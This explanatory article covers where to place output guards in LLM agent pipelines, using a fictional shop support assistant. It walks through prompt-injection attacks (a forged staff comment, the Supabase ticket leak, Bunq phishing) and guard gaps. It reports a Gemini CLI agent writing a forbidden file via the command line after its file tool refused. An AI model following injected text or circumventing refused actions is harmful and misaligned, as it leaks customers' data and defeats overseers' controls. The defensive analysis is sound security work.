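# Output filtering before delivery in LLM systems: where to check provenance and semantic coherence

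## The path from a request to a delivered answer

Output filtering is the automatic inspection of text that a large language model (LLM) has written, before that text reaches anyone. An LLM is a program that only takes in text and repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, until it has produced a reply. An LLM system adds ordinary software that gathers the model's input, carries out the searches or payments it requests, and sends its reply somewhere. The output filter is part of that software. Its position determines what it can prevent, because by the time a reply exists the system may already have read private files, sent queries to other companies and moved money.

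### One support ticket from start to finish

An imaginary shop has an automated support assistant. A customer opens a ticket on the shop's public help forum to ask for a refund on a €40 order that has not arrived. Anyone can read the ticket and comment on it. The assistant can look up the customer's private record, which holds a home address, an order history and staff notes. It can also read the shop's public help page on refunds and issue a refund. Its reply appears publicly on the ticket. These tools are ordinary. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, gives account lookups and refunds for lost orders as examples.

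The request passes through nine stages.

1. Input: the ticket arrives, along with any comments that other people have left on it.
2. Assembly of context: the shop's code joins its own instructions, a description of each tool and the text of the ticket into one long input, the context.
3. Generation: the model processes the context and writes. Its first output is a request for the customer record.
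4. Tool call: the request names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a customer number. Software outside the model carries it out.
5. Tool result: the customer record comes back, and the code adds it to the context.
6. Further generation: the model requests the help page and then the refund, with another tool call and result each time.
7. Final answer: the model writes a reply to the customer and requests no more tools.
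8. Delivery: the shop's code posts the reply on the public ticket.
9. Record: the system stores an account of the run.

The division of labour in stages 3 to 6 matters most for filtering. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request and other code performs the operation. For tools that the shop runs itself, its code receives the request, executes it, returns the result and calls the model again, repeating this until a response contains no further requests. Each time, the shop can refuse a request before executing it. However, one response can contain several tool calls, so the model may request the refund in the same batch as the help page that would show whether the customer qualifies.

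With some tools, the shop has no such moment. Anthropic runs its web search, web page fetching and code execution tools on its own servers, and one request from the shop can trigger several rounds of tool calls. These have usually finished before the shop's code receives anything. If the assistant reads the help page this way, the shop learns afterwards which page the tool fetched and what it returned.

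The record in stage 9 can cover more than the reply. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace the behaviour of LLM agents, includes instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations and intermediate claims in such a record. It points out that a correct final answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified. For example, the reply "we have refunded your order" may be true even if the shop should not have paid the refund.

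### Side effects, sinks and guards

A side effect is a change that a tool call or a delivery causes outside the pipeline. Issuing the refund and posting the reply have side effects, but looking up the customer record does not.

A sink is any place where data leaves the system's control. The public ticket is the obvious sink here, but the URL of a web page that the model requests is also one. If the model writes a customer's street name into the URL, whoever runs the website receives it, even if the final answer doesn't include it.

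A guard is a component outside the main model that inspects data at one point in the pipeline and returns a verdict. An output guard inspects the final answer, after all tool calls and before delivery. Suppose the assistant's draft confirms the refund and also quotes the customer's home address. The guard can allow the draft, redact the address, have the model retry, ask a staff member for approval, or block the draft. The shop could put other guards elsewhere, such as on incoming comments or in front of the refund tool.

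### Prompt injection

Because the ticket is public, a stranger can add a comment disguised as a note from the shop's staff, asking the assistant to confirm the delivery address on file in its reply and to refund the order in full. The comment enters the context in stage 2, next to the shop's real instructions. If the model complies, the shop has suffered a prompt injection, which means the model has followed text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction from its operator.

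Security engineers first compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the form's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that LLMs may never have an equivalent fix, because a model does not separate data from instructions and only predicts the next token in a sequence. Training a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, or marking which parts of the context are data, makes a successful attack less likely but still possible. David C therefore recommends designing the system on the assumption that attackers can always confuse the model, and using deterministic safeguards to limit what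 the system can do.

Searching the input for suspicious phrases is also of limited use, since an attacker can reword a request without limit. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. The stranger's comment is an attack of this kind, and everything in it could also appear in a genuine staff note.

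General Analysis published a demonstration similar to the support ticket example. In it, a developer asks Cursor, an AI coding assistant, to list the latest support tickets from a database hosted with Supabase. Cursor connects through a privileged role that is exempt from the rules about who may read which rows. One ticket contains planted instructions to collect private data and write it into a text field that the attacker can read. Willison, in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, calls the underlying combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. The shop's assistant has all three by design, as would almost any assistant that answers customers in public.

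Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported such a leak. The company had wrapped query results in warnings to the model and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. It found that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

An attack can also work through the answer alone. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test that their security company, Blue41, ran on the assistant of the digital bank Bunq. The attacker sends the victim €0.02 and puts instructions in the transfer description. When the victim later asks the assistant for recent transactions, the description enters the context, and the assistant's reply can become a phishing message inside the bank's own app. This is a vendor's account of its own work, but the mechanism is the one David C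 describes. The case is favourable for an output guard because the harm lies in the text of the reply, which the guard can check before the victim sees it.

Engineers take such attacks seriously, but how often criminals succeed with them is less clear. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running in the August 2026 risk list from OWASP, a software security foundation.

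### What makes a check count as protection

Computer security had a standard for mechanisms that check access long before LLMs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined how people with different clearances could share one computer when some of them might be hostile. It builds on the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely.

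The report then applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware resembled a reference monitor in that it confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the system did not always invoke this check. When a program needed input or output, it called the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the confinement switched off. The supervisor could not serve as the check either, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

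The support assistant can fail in the same ways. If the shop has a careful output guard but a developer later gives the model a tool for posting comments, text can reach the public ticket through a tool call without passing through the guard, which checks only the final answer. If the shop has no guard and relies on an instruction not to reveal addresses, that instruction sits in the same context as the stranger's comment, which can contradict it.

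Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compared current defences for LLM agents with Anderson's requirements and concluded that rules written into the prompt meet none of them. A check outside the model does better, but it protects only the paths it covers. In one experiment, the researchers gave Google's coding agent Gemini CLI a task that involved writing a file outside its permitted folder. The agent's file tool refuses such writes. In all five runs the model used the command line to write the file anyway, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

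A check placed outside the model can still be open to attack when the guard is itself an LLM. Li and colleagues examined two such guards, which approve or block the actions of coding agents. Both receive the text of the action they judge, so the agent being checked writes part of the guard's input. One guard also stored its verdicts in a file that the agent could change. The researchers did not try to craft inputs that would get a harmful action approved, so the experiment shows that an opening for attack exists but not how easily an attacker could use it.

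Designers who take the 1972 requirements literally treat the final answer as one of many channels. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) proposes a firewall that intercepts every prompt to an agent and every response from it, and requires a check at every access, not just the first. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor on the host machine, where the monitor handles every event in both directions.

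### Provenance and coherence

Most proposals for what an output guard should check use the term "provenance" or "coherence". Each term has three meanings, and a guard that checks for one may miss problems with the others.

Provenance can mean where the data that went into an answer came from and what that origin implies. The shop's code might attach a provenance label, a machine-readable tag, to each item in the context. The label records who may read the data (secrecy) and how trustworthy its source is (integrity). The customer record is secret and fairly reliable, while the stranger's comment is public and unreliable.

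In citation research, the provenance of a claim is the source that supports it. If the reply states that the shop refunds orders 14 days after a missed delivery date, the provenance of that sentence is the help page passage containing the policy. Wang and colleagues distinguish this support from influence, because a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. The stranger's comment might be the only reason an address appears in the reply, but a list of citations would omit the comment because it supports no statement there.

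"Provenance" also refers to a mark indicating that a machine wrote the text, such as a statistical watermark in the choice of words or a signed notice attached to the file. The mark does not show whether the reply is true or whether the address belongs in it.

Coherence also has several meanings. A reply can contradict itself, as when it announces a refund in one sentence and calls the same refund "under review" in the next. It can disagree with its sources, as when it promises the money in two days but the help page says ten. Agreement with sources is also called support or groundedness, and it means that the sources entail the claim. A reply can also fail to match the request, as when a customer asks about a missing parcel and gets accurate instructions for resetting a password. A semantic coherence score measures how well an answer does on one or more of these kinds of agreement.

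The stranger's attack shows why a guard needs to keep the meanings separate. A reply that quotes the customer's address can score well on all three kinds of coherence, because it contradicts nothing, matches the customer record exactly and reads as a sensible response to a question about a delivery. A secrecy label on the record would flag it. The label would not flag an invented refund deadline, because the deadline discloses nothing private, and only a comparison with the help page would expose it.

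Both comparisons need material that accumulates along the path, which is a reason to check late. Just before delivery, an output guard can have the ticket, the customer record, the help page, every tool call with its result, and the exact words the shop is about to publish. No earlier guard has all of that. But the shop already paid out the €40 in stage 6. If the output guard detects the injection and denies delivery, the address stays private, but the refund stands and the customer isn't told about the refund. The designer has to decide which checks can wait for the final answer and which must run before a tool does, when a guard has less information but can still stop the payment.

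## What a check can see at each point of the path

A guard can check only what exists when it runs, so later guards have more to check, although they can prevent less. The support assistant's path has four natural places for a guard: on the user input, before the model starts; on each tool call, before other software carries it out; on each tool response, before the model reads it; and on the final output, before delivery.

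### The four positions compared

| Position | What a guard can read | What it can still stop | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | The ticket and any comments that arrive with it | The entire run | The customer record, the tool calls to come, the reply |
| Tool call | The tool's name and arguments, and the context so far | This call, including any payment or outgoing data | The call's result, later calls, harmful text that involves no tool |
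| Tool response | The returned content and the call that produced it | The content's entry into the context | How the model would use the content |
| Final output | The exact reply, and the history of the run if the system passes it on | Delivery | Anything the system did not record |

A check at the input lets the shop turn away an abusive message or a request for medical advice before any tool runs. The shop cannot decide at that point whether to refund the €40, because a customer whose parcel is lost and one whose parcel arrived yesterday may send exactly the same message.

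Some checks need only the message itself, and these work well at the two ends of the path. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber checks each user message and each final response against a written list of what an assistant is for. The method was tested on about 2,000 labelled messages to and from four kinds of assistant. A guard with only a general description of the assistant caught 57.3% of the messages that fell outside the assistant's job. With a refined list, the guard caught 93.5% and wrongly blocked 3.6% of the legitimate messages. Uber reports that in production it wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of those it should block. *Persona Guardrail* states that these guards do not inspect intermediate actions. In the shop, a refund request and a reply confirming the refund are both within the assistant's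 job, so both would pass whether or not the payment between them was justified.

A guard in front of the refund tool can do better. If the assistant has already looked up the order, the guard can compare the amount in the tool call with the price the customer paid before the money leaves the shop's account. But it misses harm that involves no tool. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes a guard that intercepts an agent's tool calls. During testing, a model answered a malicious request by writing out instructions for taking remote control of a computer. The model requested no tool, so the guard had nothing to intercept.

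The same guard did little against injected instructions. Sidik and Rokach ran it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, files and other content that tools return. The attacks succeeded in 90.3% of 949 cases without the guard and in 88.9% with it. Sidik and Rokach attribute this to the attacks entering through tool responses, whereas the guard governs tool calls. That is probably only part of the reason, because the guard inspected 2,070 tool calls during the test and some of them must have been the harmful ones. The guard's fixed rules target dangerous tools, such as those that run arbitrary commands. A payment is a normal call for a banking assistant and is wrong only when the user never asked for it, so even a guard in the right position needs a rule that distinguishes requested payments from unrequested ones.

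A guard between a tool and the model can keep material out of the model's context. If the reply doesn't need the customer's home address, the shop can remove the address from the record before the model reads it, so no injected comment can make the model repeat it. The guard can also look for instructions in content that should contain only data. It cannot reverse the call that produced the response. This hardly matters for a lookup, but by the time the refund tool responds, the money has already been sent.

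The final position offers the most information, but a guard there reads only what the developer passes to it. *Guardrails*, a documentation page for OpenAI's agent-building library, gives an example in which the output guardrail sends the text of the reply to a second model and asks whether it contains any maths. A guard like this could catch an insult in the shop's reply but not a wrong refund deadline, because it doesn't have the help page.

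### Microsoft Foundry's intervention points

Microsoft Foundry is a cloud service for building and running AI models and agents. Its guardrails use the four positions in the table, which Microsoft calls intervention points. Each guardrail is a named collection of controls. Each control specifies a risk, the points at which to scan for it and the action to take. Classification models do the scanning.

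Only part of this scheme is a finished product. Microsoft (2025) introduced guardrails for agents at its Ignite conference. In June 2026, its documentation still marked agent guardrails as a whole as a preview, and separately marked the tool call and tool response points as previews. User input and output are the established points, and the only two that apply to a model used without an agent. Microsoft provides the previews without a service-level agreement and does not recommend them for production workloads. The shop could therefore place guards at all four points in Foundry, but the one in front of its refund tool would depend on a preview feature.

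The risks that Foundry can check also differ between models and agents. The groundedness check, which compares an answer with its sources, is in preview and works only for models. A developer can add it to a guardrail and assign the guardrail to an agent, but the check then has no effect on that agent. Detection of personal information, also in preview, does work for agents. In June 2026, then, Foundry could scan the assistant's reply for a home address but could not check the refund deadline in that reply against the help page. The only action available for an agent is to annotate and block, so the shop would need its own code to redact text, retry or request approval.

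Guardrail settings can leave gaps that are easy to overlook. In Microsoft Foundry, an agent's own guardrail completely replaces the one on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, both guardrails check for violence in the input and output, but the agent's guardrail doesn't check tool calls or tool responses. Foundry therefore scans only the user's query and the final answer for violence, using the agent's severity setting.

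An agent without a custom guardrail normally inherits its model's guardrail. But a hosted agent, which a developer supplies as packaged software for Microsoft to run, has no content safety guardrail unless the developer includes the relevant setting, according to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*. The guardrail then screens the agent's prompts and responses.

Dividing the path into four positions is convenient, but other schemes divide it differently. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework* (2026) announced the Agent Control Specification, an open standard with five checkpoints: input, LLM, state, tool execution and output. State usually means what an agent keeps between steps, such as notes it will reread. If the support assistant saved a line from the stranger's comment as a note about the customer, the line could reappear in next week's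 conversation without arriving as user input.

### OpenAI's coverage rules

OpenAI's Agents SDK, the library mentioned above, lets developers attach guardrails to agents and to tools. Once several agents share a job, these guardrails cover less than their names suggest. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives three rules:

- An input guardrail runs only if its agent comes first in the chain.
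- An output guardrail runs only if its agent writes the final answer.
- A tool guardrail covers only the function tools to which a developer has attached it.

Function tools are tools the developer defines in code. Neither the tools OpenAI hosts nor the library's built-in tools for operating a computer, running commands and editing files use this mechanism. Those built-in tools are among the most powerful an agent can have, so a developer who enables them has to restrict them by other means.

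Suppose the shop divides the support work between two agents. A reception agent reads the ticket and hands the case to a refunds agent. The refunds agent has three function tools, which fetch the comments on the ticket, fetch the customer record, and pay refunds. The shop attaches an input guardrail and an output guardrail to each agent, and a tool guardrail to the refund tool.

1. The ticket arrives, and the reception agent's input guardrail checks it.
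2. The reception agent passes the case on with a short summary. Its output guardrail does not run, because it is not producing the final output. The refunds agent's input guardrail does not run either, because the refunds agent is not first in the chain.
3. The refunds agent fetches the comments, including the one from the stranger who poses as staff. This tool has no guardrail, so nothing checks the comments.
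4. The refunds agent fetches the customer record, again without a check.
5. The refunds agent requests the payment, and the tool guardrail checks the amount and the order number.
6. The refunds agent writes the reply, and its output guardrail checks the text before delivery.

Two of the shop's five guardrails never run. The summary, the comments and the customer record pass from one component to the next unchecked. The stranger's instructions therefore reach the model in full, and only the last guardrail can keep the customer's address out of the public ticket. A developer who counted the guardrails in the code would overestimate the protection.

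OpenAI advises developers who need to check every custom tool call to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, rather than rely only on agent-level guardrails. For sensitive actions, such as cancelling an order, OpenAI's library can also pause the run until the application approves or rejects the call. Input guardrails run alongside the agent by default, so a tool may finish before the check does.

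### The argument that no single guard can be enough

The gaps described so far belong to particular products, and a vendor could close them. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that one gap would remain in any design that checks at a single level. Their example is an LLM-controlled robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

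In this account, safe operation has three parts. First, the robot's plan must match the caregiver's intent and the home's rules, which a guard can judge from the request and the rules alone. Second, the robot must be allowed to act in its environment. Staff may have closed Room 15 for a clinical procedure, for example, and only sensor data will show this. Third, the robot's actual movements (its dynamics) must be safe. A resident may step into the corridor, and nobody can know that before the robot is moving.

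The core of the proof is a comparison of two runs in which the caregiver gives the same instruction and the LLM writes the same plan, but Room 15 is open in one run and closed in the other. A guard that reads only the instruction and the plan receives identical input both times, so it has no basis for different verdicts, although the plan is safe in one run and unsafe in the other. A similar pair shows that knowing the state of the rooms is not enough to determine whether the movement will be safe. I_U, I_O and I_F denote the information available before the robot observes the world, after it has done so, and while it moves. Each set strictly contains the one before (I_U ⊂ I_O ⊂ I_F), and each part of safety depends on information missing from the smaller sets.

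To get from there to three separate layers, the authors add three requirements. A guard must approve the intent before execution begins, because physical actions are generally irreversible. A verdict on the environment must rest on observation, and a verdict on the movement must rest on the movement itself. They then show what goes wrong when a designer merges any two layers:

- If one check covers intent and environment before execution, it has to guess the state of the rooms. If it waits for the sensors, the robot may already have begun an unauthorised plan.
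- If one check covers environment and movement, permission to operate changes from moment to moment, and the robot's controller has no fixed permission to rely on.
- If one check covers intent and movement, it has to run at two different times, so it is really two checks in one component.

The paper accepts that certification in a single layer is logically possible. In the paper's terms, though, a component that ran three checks at three times would count as three layers with hidden boundaries, which are harder to audit. The claim is therefore about when checks happen. One guard program could serve all of Foundry's intervention points if it ran at each of them and someone could test each check separately.

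The comparison of runs also applies to the shop. Two customers send the same ticket, but one parcel is lost and the other has arrived, so no input guard can be right about both refunds. The argument for exactly three layers applies less well, because it relies on the danger of waiting for facts. A moving robot faces that danger, but looking up an order changes nothing outside the pipeline. The shop can let the assistant read the record first and then judge the request and the facts together before the refund tool runs. This merges two of the paper's layers without loss, as long as the lookups send nothing to outsiders. The robot also has a complete plan before it looks around, whereas the support assistant chooses each tool call after reading the last result, so its guards have to check intent and environment again at every call that matters.

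The nesting of the information sets also explains why an output guard detects an unjustified refund too late, even though it can have more information than any earlier guard. Better scoring or a larger model would not remove the delay.

Bensalem and colleagues also calculate how the layers' guarantees combine. If the three layers hold with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, their chances of failure add up to 0.23, so all three hold together with a probability of at least 0.77. If the middle layer drops to 0.75, this minimum falls to 0.62, and raising both other layers to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73, so a very good guard at one point cannot make up for a poor one elsewhere. The inputs are illustrative and not fully consistent. Two formulas that Bensalem and colleagues call exact give probabilities of 0.826 and 0.857 for the same robot. The minimum does not depend on the conflicting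 values.

The paper includes no experiment with the architecture. It cites a benchmark on which none of sixteen agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents scored much lower on behavioural safety (30.4%) than on content safety (68.4%). The authors say this is consistent with their argument but does not prove it, which is fair, since agents could fail this way for many reasons.

### How output guards have performed in tests

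There is strong experimental evidence for checking the output for one kind of harm, a known secret in the text of a reply. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) wrote three secrets into a chatbot's instructions: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. A second LLM attacked the chatbot for up to 500 rounds. In each round it sent ten prompts, scored the replies and used the five best attempts to write new prompts. The researchers compared nine configurations: no defence, each of six defences alone, all six together, and all except the output filter.

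The output filter was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions. It leaked nothing, while each of the other five single defences eventually allowed near-complete disclosure. The check on user input, which combined fixed patterns with an LLM classifier, failed first, in round 39. The last to fail, in round 277, repeated the security rules at the start and end of the instructions.

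The researchers then ran the filter three more times on its own and three more times with all the other defences, using 5,000 attacks in each run. Again there were no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, but six runs of 5,000 make 30,000. Their figure matches the total for just one of the two configurations.

Deep and colleagues give three reasons for the result. The filter is independent of the model, so it doesn't matter what story persuaded the model to reveal a secret. It is deterministic, so the same reply always gets the same verdict and no argument can change it. Its task is finite, because it checks replies against a list of three secrets instead of trying to recognize the endless ways people can ask for them.

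The last reason matters most. The paper describes input filtering, like output filtering, as independent of the model and deterministic, but input filtering was the first defence to fail. The paper's own input check was not fully deterministic, since half of it was an LLM. Unlike the input check, the output filter had a complete list of what to look for.

That list also limits what the experiment can show. The researchers counted leaks by searching replies for the exact text of the secrets, the chatbot's name and passages of its instructions. The filter searched for much the same text, so it blocked nearly every reply that would have counted as a leak, and neither search would detect a disclosure in another form. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. The experiment included only attacks, so it also does not show how often the filter would block a harmless reply. Most of the researchers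 work at Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

With every defence except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst of them scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret scores 0.30, so none of the 23 can have leaked a secret. In that run, the other defences protected the token, the ID and the code without the filter, and let through only the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions.

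The shop can use the same method when it knows the exact text it wants to protect. Its code fetches the customer record, so it can add the customer's address and phone number to the list just before checking the reply. A staff note that the customer is going through a divorce is harder to protect, because a reply could reveal this in words that aren't in the record. The method also won't catch a wrong refund deadline, because the deadline won't be on any list.

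For harms without a list, the guard has to judge meaning, and the results are much weaker. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tests Jev, a model that returns a probability in answer to a yes-or-no question, as a guard for a small LLM. The test used 970 prompts, 720 labeled harmful and 250 labeled safe. Jev first scored each prompt. The system blocked prompts scoring 0.9 or more and passed those below 0.3 to the LLM without further review. For the prompts in between, the LLM wrote an answer and Jev reviewed it before release. This selective review is appealing because most answers need no second check.

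Jev reviewed 79 answers and blocked 13. One of the researchers read the blocked answers and judged seven harmful and six safe. Adding the review reduced the number of harmful prompts answered from 47 to 40, but raised the number of safe prompts refused from 4 to 10. Within the middle band, Jev blocked 7 of 36 answers to harmful prompts and 6 of 43 answers to safe ones, so it hardly distinguished between the two groups.

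The design may have made the reviewer less accurate. Jev read each answer without the user's prompt and wrongly blocked, for example, a reply to a question about choking an opponent in judo. The prompts in the middle band were also the ones Jev had already found difficult. Reading the answer helped in some cases. The question "What is suicide?" scored 0.59 as a prompt, enough for a simple input filter with a threshold of 0.5 to block it, but the answer scored 0.03 and reached the user. The simple filter let fewer harmful prompts through to an answer than the system with selective review (17 against 40), but it refused more safe ones (27 against 10).

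Sidik and Rokach added an output filter to catch the harmful text that their tool-call guard had missed. They used Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Because the LLM under test sometimes wrote dangerous instructions and sometimes refused, they saved a fixed set of its answers and tested the filter on those. It flagged all four dangerous answers and none of three harmless ones. The first check took almost 13 seconds, and once the filter was loaded, each check took between 0.8 and 1.4 seconds. Elsewhere the paper gives an average of 1.8 seconds.

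Seven texts are very little evidence of how reliable the filter is. A filter that caught only half of all dangerous answers would still catch all four in the set about 6% of the time, and one that wrongly flagged a third of harmless answers would pass all three about 30% of the time. The four dangerous examples also came from a single model and all concerned computer attacks. Outside these seven texts, the same paper reports a false alarm in which Llama Guard 3 classified an agent's correctly formatted tool call as violent crime.

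## Effects that a later filter cannot undo

Whether a check can wait for the final answer depends on whether the shop can reverse what the earlier tool calls have changed.

### Reads, reversible writes and irreversible writes

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on how agents can adapt during a task, sorts actions into three classes. A read changes nothing outside the agent. A reversible write has an inverse, a second action that restores the earlier state. An irreversible write has no inverse, or only an impractical one. The paper treats the agent's context separately, because software can always cut it back to an earlier point. Deleting the refund from the model's context would not return the customer's €40 to the shop.

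An "undo" button is not enough to make an action reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- The system has a full record of the earlier state.
- The agent can already restore that state without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

If the assistant corrects a typing error in a staff note and the shop keeps the old version, the change meets all three conditions. The refund fails the second, because the shop normally needs the customer's cooperation to get the money back. The public reply fails the third, because even if the shop deletes it, anyone who has read the customer's address still knows it.

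Waghmare and Sufi used a five-level scale to label 536 tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. About 62% of the tools only read data, 6% allow exact restoration, and 21% fall into the strictest class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These draft labels were made with AI assistance and may be too optimistic. One of them later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and put 67 in a stricter class. The sample included all 31 tools labelled as exactly restorable, but the reviewer gave only two tools that rating.

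Even an apparent read can have effects. A database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, may call a function that changes data, and a web request can carry private data out in its URL. Waghmare and Sufi therefore used recordings of earlier agent runs to test a rule that treats web requests as irreversible once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The rule would have required approval for that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that distinguished only reads from writes. The stricter rule added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs, raising the total from 1,895 to 1,904. For the shop, this means that looking up an order in its own database counts as a read, but fetching an arbitrary web page after opening the customer record counts as an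 irreversible write.

### Four orders for one refund

Suppose the stranger's comment leads the model to try to refund an order that arrived yesterday, and the guard would detect the mistake whenever it ran. The outcome then depends on whether the guard runs before or after the refund is issued.

| Order | The money after a denial | The message after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Guard, then execute | Still in the shop's account | Not yet written, so the model can explain the refusal |
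| Execute, then guard | In the customer's account | Withheld, so the customer receives money without an explanation |
| Both at once | Depends on which finishes first | Withheld, if delivery waits for the guard |
| Stage, guard, then commit | Still in the shop's account | Drafted but unsent, and discarded along with the refund |

Checking a refund before issuing it protects the shop's money but delays every legitimate refund by the time the check takes. The model has not yet written its reply at that point, so the shop needs another check before delivering it.

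Executing the action before running the guard lets the guard read the payment company's response. This order suits lookups and changes that the shop can reverse by itself, but not payments. Running the action and the guard at once saves time, but the shop no longer controls which finishes first.

A staged write is a change that the agent proposes and the system holds in a buffer until checks pass. If the shop stages both the refund and the reply, the guard can compare them and detect a mismatch, such as a reply that promises €40 when the refund is for €400. Once the guard allows both, the shop's code should issue the refund before posting the reply. If it posted the reply first and the payment then failed, the shop would have publicly confirmed a refund that did not happen.

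### The race in OpenAI's Agents SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK runs input guardrails in parallel with the agent by default. Suppose a guardrail takes 2 seconds to trip, but the model requests a refund at 1.5 seconds and the payment service accepts it at 1.7 seconds. The library halts the run when the guardrail trips, but this does not reverse the refund the service has already accepted.

The library therefore also has a blocking mode, in which the guardrail must finish before the model starts. OpenAI says parallel execution minimises latency, but the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time the guardrail rejects a request. Blocking mode prevents both. OpenAI recommends blocking when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel execution when low latency matters more than avoiding wasted work.

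Blocking adds at most the guardrail's running time. With a 2-second guardrail and a 10-second agent run, blocking takes 12 seconds and parallel execution takes 10. Blocking delays every one of the shop's tickets by those 2 seconds but saves tokens only on the tickets that the guardrail rejects.

In the running example, the assistant usually looks up the customer and the help page before requesting the refund, so the guardrail would usually finish in time. That makes the problem harder to find in testing, because it might appear only when the guardrail is slow or when the model requests the refund in its first batch of tool calls. To keep most of the speed, a shop could let lookups in its own systems run during the check and make only the refund tool wait for the result.

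### GitHub's staged writes

GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, has built one of the most complete staged-write designs. Its Agentic Workflows let a project run an agent automatically, for example when someone opens an issue (a report or request that others can comment on). Like the shop's assistant, an agent in a public project reads text that strangers can write, and its answers are public. GitHub's *Under the hood* says the designers assume an agent will try to misuse whatever access it has.

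GitHub's *Security Architecture* sets out the sequence:

1. Ordinary code cleans the incoming text. It removes control characters, for instance, and replaces links to unapproved websites.
2. The agent runs in an isolated environment with read-only permissions. A firewall limits which websites it can contact.
3. When the agent wants to post a comment or propose a code change, it submits a structured request. The system saves the request in a buffer and changes nothing on GitHub.
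4. After the agent has finished, a separate threat-detection job examines the buffered requests, any code changes and the workflow's original instructions. This job has no write permission either.
5. If the detection job finds no threat, other jobs with narrow write permissions carry out the requests. A job that creates issues, for example, can write issues but cannot change code.

The project's owners decide in advance which types of write the agent may request and how many of each. By default, GitHub's *Safe Outputs* allows one new issue, one comment and five calls to add labels in a run, if the owners have enabled those types. Before the write jobs publish anything, they enforce these limits and sanitise the text, for example by removing unapproved links. Ordinary code does this, so the limit still holds if a malicious comment persuades the agent to request a sixth label call.

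The detection job is less predictable because, by default, it relies on an LLM. The LLM checks for a prompt injection, a leaked secret and a malicious code change, answering yes or no for each. A single yes stops all the writes. Owners can add conventional scanners or switch detection off. By default, the detector uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misleads one may also mislead the other. If both are misled, the attacker still gets only the types and numbers of writes that the owners have allowed.

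The design fails closed. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, if the detection process itself breaks, for example because of a network error, the workflow stops and applies no writes. A guardrails library from OpenAI does the opposite by default. If a guardrail cannot run, the library reports that nothing tripped and continues, although developers can turn on a strict mode that raises an error. GitHub and OpenAI both call their default "fail-safe". A shop using OpenAI's default could publish an unchecked reply because someone misspelled the name of the guard's model.

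Some harmful actions stay within the limits. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) acknowledges that an agent may write something that looks legitimate but is inappropriate in context, and recommends monitoring and periodic review. In the shop, a limit of one refund per ticket would stop a flood of refunds but would still allow one unjustified refund.

### What staging costs

Research prototypes give a better idea of how well staging works and how long it takes. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built *Cordon*, which applies file changes to a private copy and holds external effects, including the final answer to the user, in an outbox. Before releasing anything, Cordon checks how the task's steps fit together, for example whether a secret has passed from a log into a summary and then into an outgoing message.

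The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that contained a harmful effect. The effect went through in every workflow without protection, and Cordon stopped all 45. Imitations of nine kinds of existing defence stopped 14 in total, though each workflow tested only one kind. The same team designed the workflows and the rules Cordon enforces, so the result shows the mechanism works on the problems it was built for. An attacker who knew the rules might succeed more often.

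The average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when the reviewer approved every request. The extra time came from waiting for approval. Excluding that wait, tasks finished about a quarter faster than without Cordon, which the researchers attribute to stopping harmful runs early. Every task contained something harmful, so the saving is weak evidence of how Cordon would affect ordinary support work.

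Staging also prevents an agent from seeing the real result of its own write. Cordon solves this well for files by letting the agent read its private copy, so only the agent sees an edit straight away. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a similar workspace, in which later reads either reflect the edit or carry a warning that they are out of date.

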